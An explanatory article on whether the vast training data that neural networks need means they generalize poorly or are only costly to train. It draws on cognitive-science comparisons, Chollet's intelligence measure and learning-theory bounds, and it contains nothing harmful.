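# Does needing vast training data mean that an AI system generalizes poorly, or only that it is expensive to train?

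## What is sample inefficiency, and what is the disagreement about?

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little data or experience to reach a given level of performance. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, image recognizers and game-playing programs, is much less sample-efficient than people, who learn to talk, drive a car or play a new video game from a small fraction of the data. Researchers mostly accept that this gap exists but disagree about its size and, above all, about what it means. Some think it only makes training expensive, while others see it as a sign that these systems learn in a way that will fail on problems unlike those in their training, even if they score well on tests.

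### What a model learns from

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between its units. Researchers start a language model with random weights, so it produces nonsense, and then train it to predict how sentences continue, one word at a time (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The examples it learns from are its training data. If someone learns to identify birds from 100 different photographs, the training data amount to 100 items, however often the learner goes back over them (Our World in Data, 2026). For a language model, each item is a token, which is a word or a piece of one.

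The loss measures how wrong a prediction was. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If a network is shown a picture of a heron and gives "heron" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. When the probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. Training changes the weights in a very long series of small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss.

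A low loss on the training data proves little, because a large enough network could memorize all 100 photographs with their labels. Memorization would not help it recognize a heron in a new photograph. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training, as a test set, to measure generalization, which is performance on cases that the training set did not contain. A network can generalize by interpolation, which means answering a new case by blending nearby training cases. (Some authors use the word only when the new case lies inside the convex hull of the training data, roughly the region that a tight skin around all the data points would enclose.) A network can also learn a rule, but the rule may be a bad one. DT Next's *Vision gap* describes image systems that rely on surface texture and so mistake a hairless Sphynx cat for an elephant. Texture is a shortcut here, meaning a rule that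 works on the training data but fails when an incidental correlation breaks, in this case the one between cats and fur. A rule based on shape would have fitted the ordinary cat photographs just as well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favor one rule over others that fit the data equally well.

A test is in distribution when its cases come from the same source as the training data. Photos of herons taken by the same photographers in the same marshes are in distribution, while images from a night-time infrared camera are out of distribution. This change of source is called a distribution shift. A claim about out-of-distribution performance should state what changed, since a new camera is a much milder change than a new task. Even mild changes can cause failures that no amount of in-distribution testing would reveal. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*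 reports an argument by Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues that a model may be superhuman at the game it trained on and incompetent after small variations in the game's design.

How often a system encounters new situations in use depends on coverage, the share of real situations that its training represented. Full coverage is hard because of the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together make up a sizeable part of what a system encounters. A vandalised stop sign is rare, for example, but a car that drives every day will encounter something rare quite often.

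Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous general collection of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round on narrower material, such as legal questions with answers that lawyers wrote. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a task such as an algebra problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, RLVR can take hundreds to thousands of attempts at a single task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The usual comparisons with people count only pretraining.

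### How large the gap is

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 15 waking hours a day, that comes to about 200 million words by age 18. The essay compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions of training tokens for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. If that range runs from 10 trillion to 200 trillion, the model gets between 50,000 and a million tokens for each word the person takes in. The upper end is the essay's own estimate, and developers report lower figures. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, gives a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, or about 160,000 per word. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, or about 60,000 per word.

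These factors are rough estimates. A token averages perhaps three-quarters of an English word, and the count depends on how a developer's software divides text. The Motif team estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion by other developers' methods. Corrections of that size barely affect a factor of 100,000. The human figure is less certain. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), the report on a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, estimates that a child is exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, and to under 100 million by age 13. The podcast's figure of two thousand words an hour comes to 11 million a year, so it may be too high, and a lower figure would widen the gap between humans and models.

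Published estimates of the gap therefore differ. Warstadt and colleagues put it at three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, at four or five, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) at five to six. Both BabyLM reports use the same figure for children, so their estimates differ because of the figures they use for models. Compared with a child's 100 million words, a trillion words is four orders of magnitude more, ten trillion is five, and a hundred trillion, about three times the DeepSeek-V4 corpus, is six. The gap also depends on the child's age. In an interview with Stanford Engineering, Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, compared the 500 billion words used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the 15 million that a 16-month-old has probably heard, a factor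 of about 33,000.

A more serious objection is that the division compares unlike things. Sample efficiency depends on what the learner already knows, and the word count excludes a child's evolved abilities and everything else the child sees and hears. It also depends on the level of performance being measured, and the child and the model end at different levels. The DeepSeek-V4 corpus includes mathematics, program code, scientific papers and text in many languages, which is more than any adult has read or needs for a conversation in English.

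The comparison is cleaner when the amount of data is held fixed. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Frank, who notes that toddlers produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would be "a nonsense generator" after 30 million. But GPT-2 is only one older design. Entrants in the first BabyLM competition could train on at most 100 million words, though they could reuse the same text without counting it again. On the competition's own tests, which dealt largely with grammar and language understanding, the winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words, so most of that data seems unnecessary for those skills. Warstadt and colleagues still regard humans as the best language learners. The gap between humans and models is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the skill measured.

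### Learning in training and learning afterwards

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two kinds of efficiency. Training-time efficiency is the sample efficiency of the process that sets the model's weights. Test-time efficiency is how few examples or actions the finished model needs to master a new task, usually without changing its weights.

GPT-3 needed far more data for pretraining than it did to pick up a new word afterward. Pretraining on 300 billion tokens gave it the ability to use an invented word in a sentence when the user supplied a definition and one example, or none. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from material in its input while its weights stay the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls it zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot according to the number of worked examples in the input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020),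 the paper that introduced GPT-3, listed poor sample efficiency in pretraining among the model's limitations, but in the same passage claimed a step toward human-like efficiency at test time.

People who cite one-shot learning as proof that the data gap has closed are confusing what the finished model can do with how much data its training took. It is equally common to make the opposite mistake and assume that a model trained on trillions of tokens must need thousands of examples to learn anything new. It is still unclear how much a finished model learns from its input. The GPT-3 paper leaves open whether the model learned a task from the examples it was given or recognized one it had already met in pretraining. According to the paper, learning from the examples was likely for tasks with nonsense words but not possible for translation. The difference matters because recognition doesn't help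 with a task unlike any the model has met before.

### The cost view, the deficit view and the ceiling claim

The cost view is that sample inefficiency makes training expensive but does not by itself limit how well the trained system generalizes. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) frames the issue this way, describing training on trillions of words as excessively expensive and more efficient methods as a way to control the cost. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that a person who had to read every public code repository before writing competent software would not be worth training, but a model that had to do the same could spread the expense over billions of sessions. The essay only partly agrees with the cost view, since it adds that some jobs, including software engineering, present problems far from the training data every day. The cost view does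 not imply that present models generalize well. Its holders can accept that models often fail on unfamiliar problems, as long as something other than sample inefficiency explains the failures, perhaps thin coverage in the training data or a model that is too small.

The deficit view is that sample inefficiency is a symptom of a way of learning that generalizes poorly. A learner that accumulates many narrow regularities, where a better one would find a few general ones, needs examples of each and has little to go on in cases that none of them covers. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* draws the same connection in conjecturing a training method that would make networks far more sample-efficient and, by the same change, much better at generalizing. Someone who holds the deficit view can still expect more data to help, but expects large amounts of it to bring only small improvements.

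The ceiling claim, the strong form of the deficit view, is that no amount of added data removes the weakness out of distribution. This claim can easily become impossible to test. *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, an Indian Express article about a paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, describes how human experts collect new data and rebuild models that have failed in new scenarios. Each such scenario is then in distribution, but a defender of the claim can always point to a new one. To make the claim testable, its defender must name the kind of shift in advance (say, games published after the training cutoff) and predict that successive models will keep failing on it.

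The positions differ on what would happen to a model in three situations. "More varied" here means ten times as much data from a much wider range of sources and tasks.

| Situation | Cost view | Deficit view | Ceiling claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more data of the same kind | Test scores rise, with diminishing returns, and results on unfamiliar cases rise too | Test scores rise; results on unfamiliar cases rise much less | Test scores rise; results on unfamiliar cases level off short of competence |
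| Ten times more varied data | Broad gains, including on tasks absent from the new data | Gains mainly where the new data fall, with some spillover nearby | Gains as far as the new data reach, and the same drop beyond |
| A task unlike any in training | Data hunger is no reason to expect failure; a few examples in the input may be enough | Results well below what test scores suggest, less so after wider training | Failure, in this model and in successors with more data |

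Strictly, the cost view is only that needing vast data and generalizing poorly are unconnected, so its column shows what one would expect if nothing else limited the model. A sharper test is to compare two models with the same in-distribution score, one of which needed ten times the data. If the cost view is right, they should do about equally well on unfamiliar cases, whereas the model that needed more data should do worse if the deficit view is right.

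The answer matters for AI risk because developers and governments judge how dangerous a system is partly by its test scores, for example on breaking into computer networks. A system that fails on anything new would be less dangerous than those scores suggest, since a real defender may do something unlike anything in the training data. If the cost view is right, a system's need for vast training data is no reason to think its scores overstate the danger. Even if the deficit view is right, they could overstate it only slightly. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay points out that developers can bring common office tasks into distribution by training on them. If the steps of a dangerous task are also mostly common, a system with broad enough training might seldom encounter anything new while carrying it out.

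## How does the argument from data hunger to poor generalization run?

The deficit view rests on an argument that uses how much data a learner needed to draw a conclusion about what it must have learned. The full argument has five steps.

1. People reach a given level of skill from little data.
2. They manage this because they form general models, such as an idea of what causes what, and one general model covers many cases.
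3. Neural networks need far more data to reach the same level.
4. So networks must form something less general, a large stock of narrow regularities that each need their own examples.
5. Narrow regularities are no guide to cases that none of them covers, so networks fail where their data run out.

Steps 1 and 3 are observations, though the size of the gap is hard to measure. Steps 2 and 4 are inferences to the best explanation, so they hold only if the rival explanations are worse. Step 5 is close to a deduction, but how often it matters depends on coverage.

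The argument depends mostly on step 4, but there are at least three other possible explanations for the gap in data. First, a network starts from random weights, whereas a person brings evolved abilities and years of experience to any new task, so the extra data may only supply the missing background. Second, each example moves the weights only slightly, so a network could need a million examples to learn a rule that a person sees after ten, and still learn the same rule. Third, developers may use more data than a skill requires, as the results of the BabyLM competition suggest for grammar. If any of these explains the gap, the trained network could generalize as well as a person does.

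### From slow learning to narrow knowledge

A detailed case for steps 2 and 4 comes from cognitive science. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) distinguish pattern recognition, which finds features shared by cases with the same label, from model-building, which finds the causes behind what we observe. They think human learning is mainly model-building. On the standard test of handwritten digits, the best networks come very close to human accuracy after training on 6,000 images of each digit. But a person can learn an unfamiliar character from one example, and then draw new versions of it, divide it into pen strokes and invent related characters. Lake and colleagues conclude that the person has learned a concept as well as a way of sorting images.

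Their second example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) trained for about 924 hours, almost 500 times the two hours of practice that a professional gamer had, and reached less than 10% of the gamer's score. Later versions reached 83% and 96%. The version that reached 83% was at 46% after 231 hours and below 3.5% after two hours. Random play gets about 1.5%. Two of the authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the professional's average after at most 20 minutes of practice. Their trial was informal, but it agrees with the common experience that people grasp the basics of such a game within minutes.

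Lake and colleagues infer from the learning curves that people and the network may be learning different kinds of knowledge, using different learning mechanisms, "or both". Which of these is true is crucial for step 4, because a network with a different mechanism could still learn the same knowledge, only more slowly. Learning curves don't show whether it does.

The better evidence in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" doesn't depend on the amount of training data. The paper lists new goals that a person could adopt in Frostbite with little or no retraining, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, or touching every ice floe exactly once. A DQN would have to train again for each. A person and a DQN with nearly equal scores may therefore have learned very different things. Some of this difference comes from the DQN's design, though, since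 it maps screen images to actions that maximize the score and has no input for a new goal.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring extensive experience to a new game, while the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was another way of making their point that people never start from scratch, so machines meant to learn like people shouldn't either. The reply works for their purpose of describing what human-like AI would need, but it doesn't support step 4, because it accepts that the head start explains at least part of the gap.

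### From narrow knowledge to failure on unfamiliar cases

The psychologist Gary Marcus directly linked data hunger to failure outside the training data. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he listed data hunger first among ten problems and argued that several of the ten extend a single problem, which is that networks interpolate between known examples but cannot extrapolate beyond the region they occupy.

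His clearest demonstration dates from 1997, when he trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, for which the right output is the input. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, so that 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. He trained the networks only on even numbers. Afterwards they gave the right output for those numbers and for some new even ones, but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, for example, they output 14. Adding units or layers did not help.

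The problem is the last binary digit, which is 0 in every even number. "Copy the input" and "copy the input but end in 0" therefore fit the training data equally well. Training also changes a weight only in proportion to the activity of the unit it leads from, so the weights from the last input unit, which was always 0, never changed. Training on more even numbers would not have changed them either.

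These networks failed outside their training data, but the experiment did not measure data hunger. They failed because of the kind of data they were trained on, and the amount made no difference. Marcus writes that data hunger, vulnerability to fooling and poor transfer can all be seen as extensions of this problem, but the experiment did not test this proposed common cause. He also allows that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. This is compatible with the ceiling claim, since infinite data could leave nothing outside the training region, while a finite amount may always leave something.

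One of Marcus's examples, now outdated, is the invented word "schmister." If someone explains that it means a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, a listener can immediately work out who has one. Marcus held that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions from a verbal definition. Two years later, GPT-3's handling of invented words showed that, at least for new words, a system that needed vast training data could still learn quickly after training.

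Games offer a broader test of step 5, because designers keep producing new ones. Marcus cites a study in which a DeepMind system trained on the brick-breaking game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Julian Togelius and his colleagues write in a 2026 paper, according to Popular Science, that a language model facing a game it has not seen will meet with "almost certain failure". Their proposed test requires a system to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without prior training on any of them, in about the time a person would need. Earlier successes are weak evidence that a system could do this, because most relied on systems "finely tuned to a single game", according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*.

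If the claim about unseen games is right, it supports the argument's conclusion more than step 4. Togelius and colleagues attribute the human advantage largely to lived experience. Players have spent years handling objects, and designers tailor games to human intuition and common sense. This is the head-start explanation again, and it doesn't rule out that a system with comparable experience would do well.

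The data gap in games is also not always large. Popular Science mentions a reinforcement learning system that may need about 37 hours of play to finish a game that a typical person finishes in under 10. That gap of roughly four times is much smaller than the one in Frostbite, yet Togelius and colleagues consider playing unfamiliar games far from solved. The comparison is loose, because the 37-hour figure is for a different kind of system from the language models they expect to fail.

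The claim may also soon be out of date. Google DeepMind describes its SIMA 2 agent, which uses the company's Gemini language model to reason, as a significant step toward playing 3D games that it did not train on. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of game-like puzzles that a system must work out as it goes, top models scored below 1% at release, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, but scores have risen steeply since. Outside games, Togelius (2026) writes in *Advice for young researchers* that AI agents were mediocre at coding and terrible at mathematics two years earlier and are now "in some senses, superhuman at both". Data-hungry systems evidently became very capable in other areas despite failing on new games.

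### How data can buy skill

High skill doesn't refute the deficit view, however, because a system can become skilled through practice alone. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) illustrates this with a lookup table that pairs situations with the right actions. Given a new situation, the table returns the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, it can "solve" any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. Adding entries improves its play but not its ability to generalize, which depends only on how it measures similarity.

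Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which played the strategy game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

The table does what Chollet calls local generalization, which means handling new cases from a known source after sampling that source densely. Broad generalization covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee, as when a robot makes coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet criticized the deep learning of 2019 for generalizing only locally.

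To measure what skill tests miss, he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into skill over some scope of tasks, weighted by how much generalization the tasks demand. In simplified notation, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value one places on solving it. The sum Σ runs over the possible courses of training that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower. The other three terms use algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

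- **GD, generalization difficulty.** Take the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. GD is the amount of new program needed to turn it into the shortest one that solves the task in testing, as a fraction of the latter's length. The calculation may also draw on whatever the system contained at the start. GD is 0 if the training solution already suffices and approaches 1 if it is almost no help.
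- **P, priors.** This is the fraction of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- **E, experience.** This is the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training, added up and put on the same scale. If a slow learner fails to absorb something, the same information counts again the next time, so E can exceed 1.

Chollet gives an example of generalization difficulty. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and is labeled "true", that rule fails, while a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Storing examples can therefore generalize better than a short rule, which counts against equating memorization with failure to generalize.

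Suppose two learners solve the same task, with a generalization difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.1 for both. One needs experience of 0.4, which gives a score of 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The other needs 4.9, which gives 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1. They end up equally skilled, but the first counts as ten times as intelligent on this task. Very dense training data also lower the score by reducing generalization difficulty. If the training situations include nearly everything in the test, the training solution is already good enough, and generalization difficulty falls toward zero.

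### Is the link true by definition?

Part of the argument follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence. The definition divides by experience, so a learner that needs more experience to reach the same skill is less intelligent. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) further infers that a system that is more intelligent on this definition is also more generally intelligent.

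But neither statement shows that a finished model will fail on unfamiliar cases. Chollet's score measures the learning process. He treats what that process produces, such as a trained network, as separate and calls it a skill program. A wasteful process could produce a skill program that handles unfamiliar cases well, and the process would score low only because of the waste.

The formula can give a high score even to a model with an enormous training history. Suppose the pretrained model is the starting system, and the formula measures how efficiently it learns a new task. What the model learned in pretraining then counts as priors, but only to the extent that it helps with that task, because Chollet's measure barely penalizes irrelevant knowledge. A model trained on trillions of tokens with almost no bearing on a difficult new task would score very well if it then mastered the task from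 three examples. Its score would reflect its efficiency at test time and would hardly depend on how much pretraining it had.

Chollet treats the weakness of deep learning as an empirical matter. He cites evidence that the networks of 2019 generalized only locally, and allows that methods derived from deep learning might later do better, though researchers would need more than high skill to show it. He also describes generalization as an axis "orthogonal" to priors and experience. He means that adding data can raise skill without improving generalization, but by the same reasoning, we cannot tell from the size of a training set how well the system generalizes.

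He also doesn't offer the definition as the "one true" account of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of his proposal, expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Someone who rejects the definition altogether can still hold that data-hungry learners generalize poorly, but needs evidence for that claim.

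### One cause or several

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, but even more so.

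The comparison is persuasive because it assumes that quick learning and later success have a common cause. Asked what the second student had before the 100 hours, Sutskever says the "it" factor, a talent that presumably explains both. But if a third student had the same talent and practiced for 10,000 hours anyway, we would have little reason to expect worse results than the second student's, unless so much practice narrows a person. Long practice is a bad sign only if the student needed it. Developers give models every problem they can find, whether or not fewer would do, so the amount of training doesn't show how much a model needed.

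Patel then asks why models need so much more data than people and, separately, why it is so much harder to teach them what one wants. Just before this, Sutskever had discussed value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. He says a value function would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but anything one can do with it one can also do without it, "just more slowly". He thus treats the lack of a value function as something that only makes training more expensive. He names poor generalization as the more fundamental problem.

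When he discusses people, however, he does not separate efficiency from robustness. He grants that evolution may explain why they learn to see and move so well, and perhaps why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have shaped how people learn them. If people are reliable, robust and quick to learn even there, he argues, they may "have just better machine learning, period". This answers only the evolutionary half of the head-start explanation, since someone who takes up programming at 18 still has 18 years of other experience.

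All these versions of the argument treat narrow learning as a common cause of data hunger and poor generalization, and the general reply is that data hunger can have other causes. Data hunger is weaker evidence of narrow learning the more often it would occur without it. Suppose narrow learning initially seems as likely as not, and always produces data hunger. If a network that learned general rules would be data-hungry only one time in ten, observing data hunger raises the probability of narrow learning from 50% to 91%. The probability rises only to 56% if such a network would be data-hungry eight times in ten because it starts from random weights and learns in small steps.

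A system can also need a lot of data and still generalize well. A network might rely on narrow regularities early in training and find a general rule later, after using just as much data as a network that never finds one. Nor does needing little data guarantee good generalization. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, needed hardly any training data because engineers had built in its knowledge of chess, but neither the program nor that knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games.

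## What does learning theory say about the link between sample size and generalization?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to examples will hold for new cases. It can show whether needing vast data and generalizing poorly have to go together, because researchers can independently vary the number of examples, the rules the learner considers and the source of the test cases in a model.

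### How many examples a learner needs

A hypothesis is a rule that gives every possible input a label, such as "heron" or "not heron". A learner's hypothesis class, H, is the set of rules it can end up with. Its sample complexity is the number of examples it needs for its final rule to mislabel at most a fraction ε of new cases, with at most a probability δ that an unlucky sample leads to a worse rule. Theorists call learning to this standard probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

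Suppose the learner picks any hypothesis that labels all m of its training examples correctly, and the examples come independently from one source. Call a hypothesis bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of the cases from that source. A bad hypothesis gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and m of them in a row with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives:

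m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3. If it takes 1,000 bits to specify a hypothesis, the class can contain 2^1000 of them, so ln|H| is about 693 and about 69,600 examples are enough. If it takes 10 bits, the class can contain only 1,024 hypotheses, and about 990 examples are enough. Cutting δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds only about 1,100 examples in either case.

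The learner with 10-bit hypotheses has the stronger inductive bias and needs about a seventieth of the data. But the stronger bias helps only if the true rule, or something close to it, is among the hypotheses the learner considers. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether a mango is good from its color and softness. A learner that considers only straight lines through the color-softness plane will find the best line after a few mangoes. But if color makes no difference, and a third of the mangoes are too hard, a third are good and a third are mushy, no line separates the good ones from both other groups. Even the best line then mislabels a third of the mangoes, however many the learner trains on.

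The formula fails for classes with infinitely many members, such as all lines in a plane, so theorists replace ln|H| with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lines in a plane can split three points (not in a row) in all eight ways, but they cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The number of examples that is enough then grows in proportion to the VC dimension, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples gives a guarantee that holds for every source. Counting a model's adjustable numbers is a poor substitute for the VC dimension because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the sine curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number and an infinite VC dimension.

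A learner needs some bias to generalize. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners do equally well on average if every possible labeling of the inputs is equally likely. The labels a learner has seen would then carry no information about the others, and more data would help only by leaving fewer cases unseen.

### Why the classical bounds fail for large networks

A large network can represent so many hypotheses that the classical bounds require far more examples than developers use. One possible explanation for this gap is that training only reaches a small, simple subset of those hypotheses. An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) counts against this. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. With the same training settings, the network still fit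 the training set perfectly, and it was wrong on 90% of test images, the same as random guessing. With the true labels, networks of this kind also fit the training data almost perfectly, but their test error is low.

A guarantee that depends only on which hypotheses training can reach has to hold for both the real and the arbitrary labels, so it cannot rule out a test error of 90% on the real ones. The usual safeguards against memorization, such as penalties on large weights, don't explain the difference in test error either, because test accuracy on real labels was only slightly worse when Zhang and colleagues switched those safeguards off. The experiment proves that these networks can memorize tens of thousands of arbitrary labels, but not that they merely memorize when the labels follow a pattern. Their low test error on real labels suggests that they learn something more general.

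Double descent is another finding that conflicts with the classical picture. In that picture, test error falls as a model gets larger, then rises once the model is flexible enough to fit noise. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, researchers found that in neural networks and several other kinds of model the error peaks at about the size where the model can just fit the training data perfectly. If the model grows further, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. (Theorists call the size at the peak the interpolation threshold, but by "interpolation" they mean a perfect fit to the training data, not the blending of nearby cases.)

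Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that both findings can be explained by soft inductive biases, which favor some hypotheses over others without ruling any out. His main example is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, with as many as 150 powers of x. Training minimizes the error on the data plus a penalty, the sum of γ^j × w_j² over all the terms, where γ is greater than 1 and so penalizes higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, the model learns the line, because higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher powers to fit the noise. The networks behaved the same way with real and random labels. Wilson explains double descent similarly. Beyond the peak, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and as the model grows, the simple ones take up more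 of the space that training searches.

A flexible model does not necessarily need a lot of data. Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of order 15 with an unpenalized one of the same order and with a polynomial of order 2, on three problems and a range of sample sizes. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as the other two on every problem and at every sample size, including small ones.

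There is also a bound that fits this account. Before looking at the data, give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2m]

The formula no longer depends on the size of the class, and each hypothesis has its own penalty. Suppose the weight halves with every bit needed to describe the hypothesis. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error at most 8 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten categories needs about 166,000 bits for the labels alone. The formula then allows a gap of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Real networks need far more than 1,000 bits, but Wilson cites a calculation of this kind that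 put the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights at no more than 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that rely on the simplicity of individual hypotheses. A hypothesis that is short in one description language can be long in another, and they know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalization. Wilson's bound does not fully answer them, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance and is tighter for whichever hypotheses those weights favor. The claim that short computer programs should get the high weights is empirical. Wilson cites evidence that both real data and neural networks lean toward short descriptions. If that is right, large networks generalize because their bias suits the data, and the number of examples is only part of the explanation.

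### When the test cases come from somewhere else

All these guarantees assume that training and test cases come from the same source. Marcus's networks trained on even numbers, so the guarantees would cover them only if the test numbers were even too.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for two different sources. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of current users (the source domain) and then has to work for a new user (the target domain). For any hypothesis in the class:

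target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Each pair of hypotheses in the class has a rate of disagreement with each other on source cases and another on target cases. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single hypothesis in the class achieves.

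To prove the bound, let h* be the hypothesis that achieves λ. The filter's target error is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the filter and h* disagree on target cases. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source cases by at most half the divergence, and their disagreement rate on source cases is at most the sum of their source errors. The source and target errors of h* add up to λ, so the filter's target error is at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ.

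More email from current users reduces only the source error, and only as far as the best hypothesis in the class allows. The divergence and λ stay the same because they depend on the two sources and the class. If the source error is 4%, half the divergence is 15 points and λ is 3%, the target error can be as high as 22%. If ten times the data cuts the source error to 1%, that limit falls only to 19%. More unlabeled email from both groups would improve the estimate of the divergence but would not reduce the divergence itself. To reduce it, the developers would have to change the source, for example by collecting email from a wider range of people.

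This does not establish the ceiling claim, because the bound is an upper limit and actual error can be far below it. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider the bound's condition for successful transfer far too strict. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then tested on photographs where that pixel is yellow. If the hypothesis class includes rules that depend on the pixel, the divergence can reach its maximum, yet nobody expects a real network to fail because of one pixel.

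Under this bound, sample efficiency and robustness could be related through the size of the hypothesis class. Narrowing the class lowers the number of examples needed. It also leaves fewer pairs of hypotheses that can disagree, so the divergence cannot rise. But if narrowing the class removes the rules that work in both domains, λ rises and the advantage may disappear.

### Rules that random examples cannot settle

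In tasks such as arithmetic, a rule should give the right answer for every input. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) uses the established term exact learning for this goal. It is the most demanding form of out-of-distribution generalization, because the test may consist entirely of inputs the learner gets wrong.

György and colleagues give an example with two simple rules for comparing a pair of whole numbers written in binary. One rule answers yes if the left number is greater than the right, and the other also answers yes if they are equal. The rules therefore disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10^15 pairs of random 50-digit binary numbers. Until such a pair turns up in training, no learner can know which rule produced the labels. They prove that any learner given fewer than about 560 trillion random examples has, for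 at least one of the two rules, at least a 1 in 4 chance of failing to identify it. Getting the average error below 1% takes only around 10,000 examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The first theorem assumes random examples and a learner that must be able to find either rule. Another theorem covers a learner that has to find only one rule, provided the learner has no built-in preference between the two labels or among the positions of the input digits. Simple networks trained in the usual way meet that condition, and they need about as many examples to learn the "greater or equal" rule. György and colleagues say that a similar result holds for transformers, the type of network behind language models.

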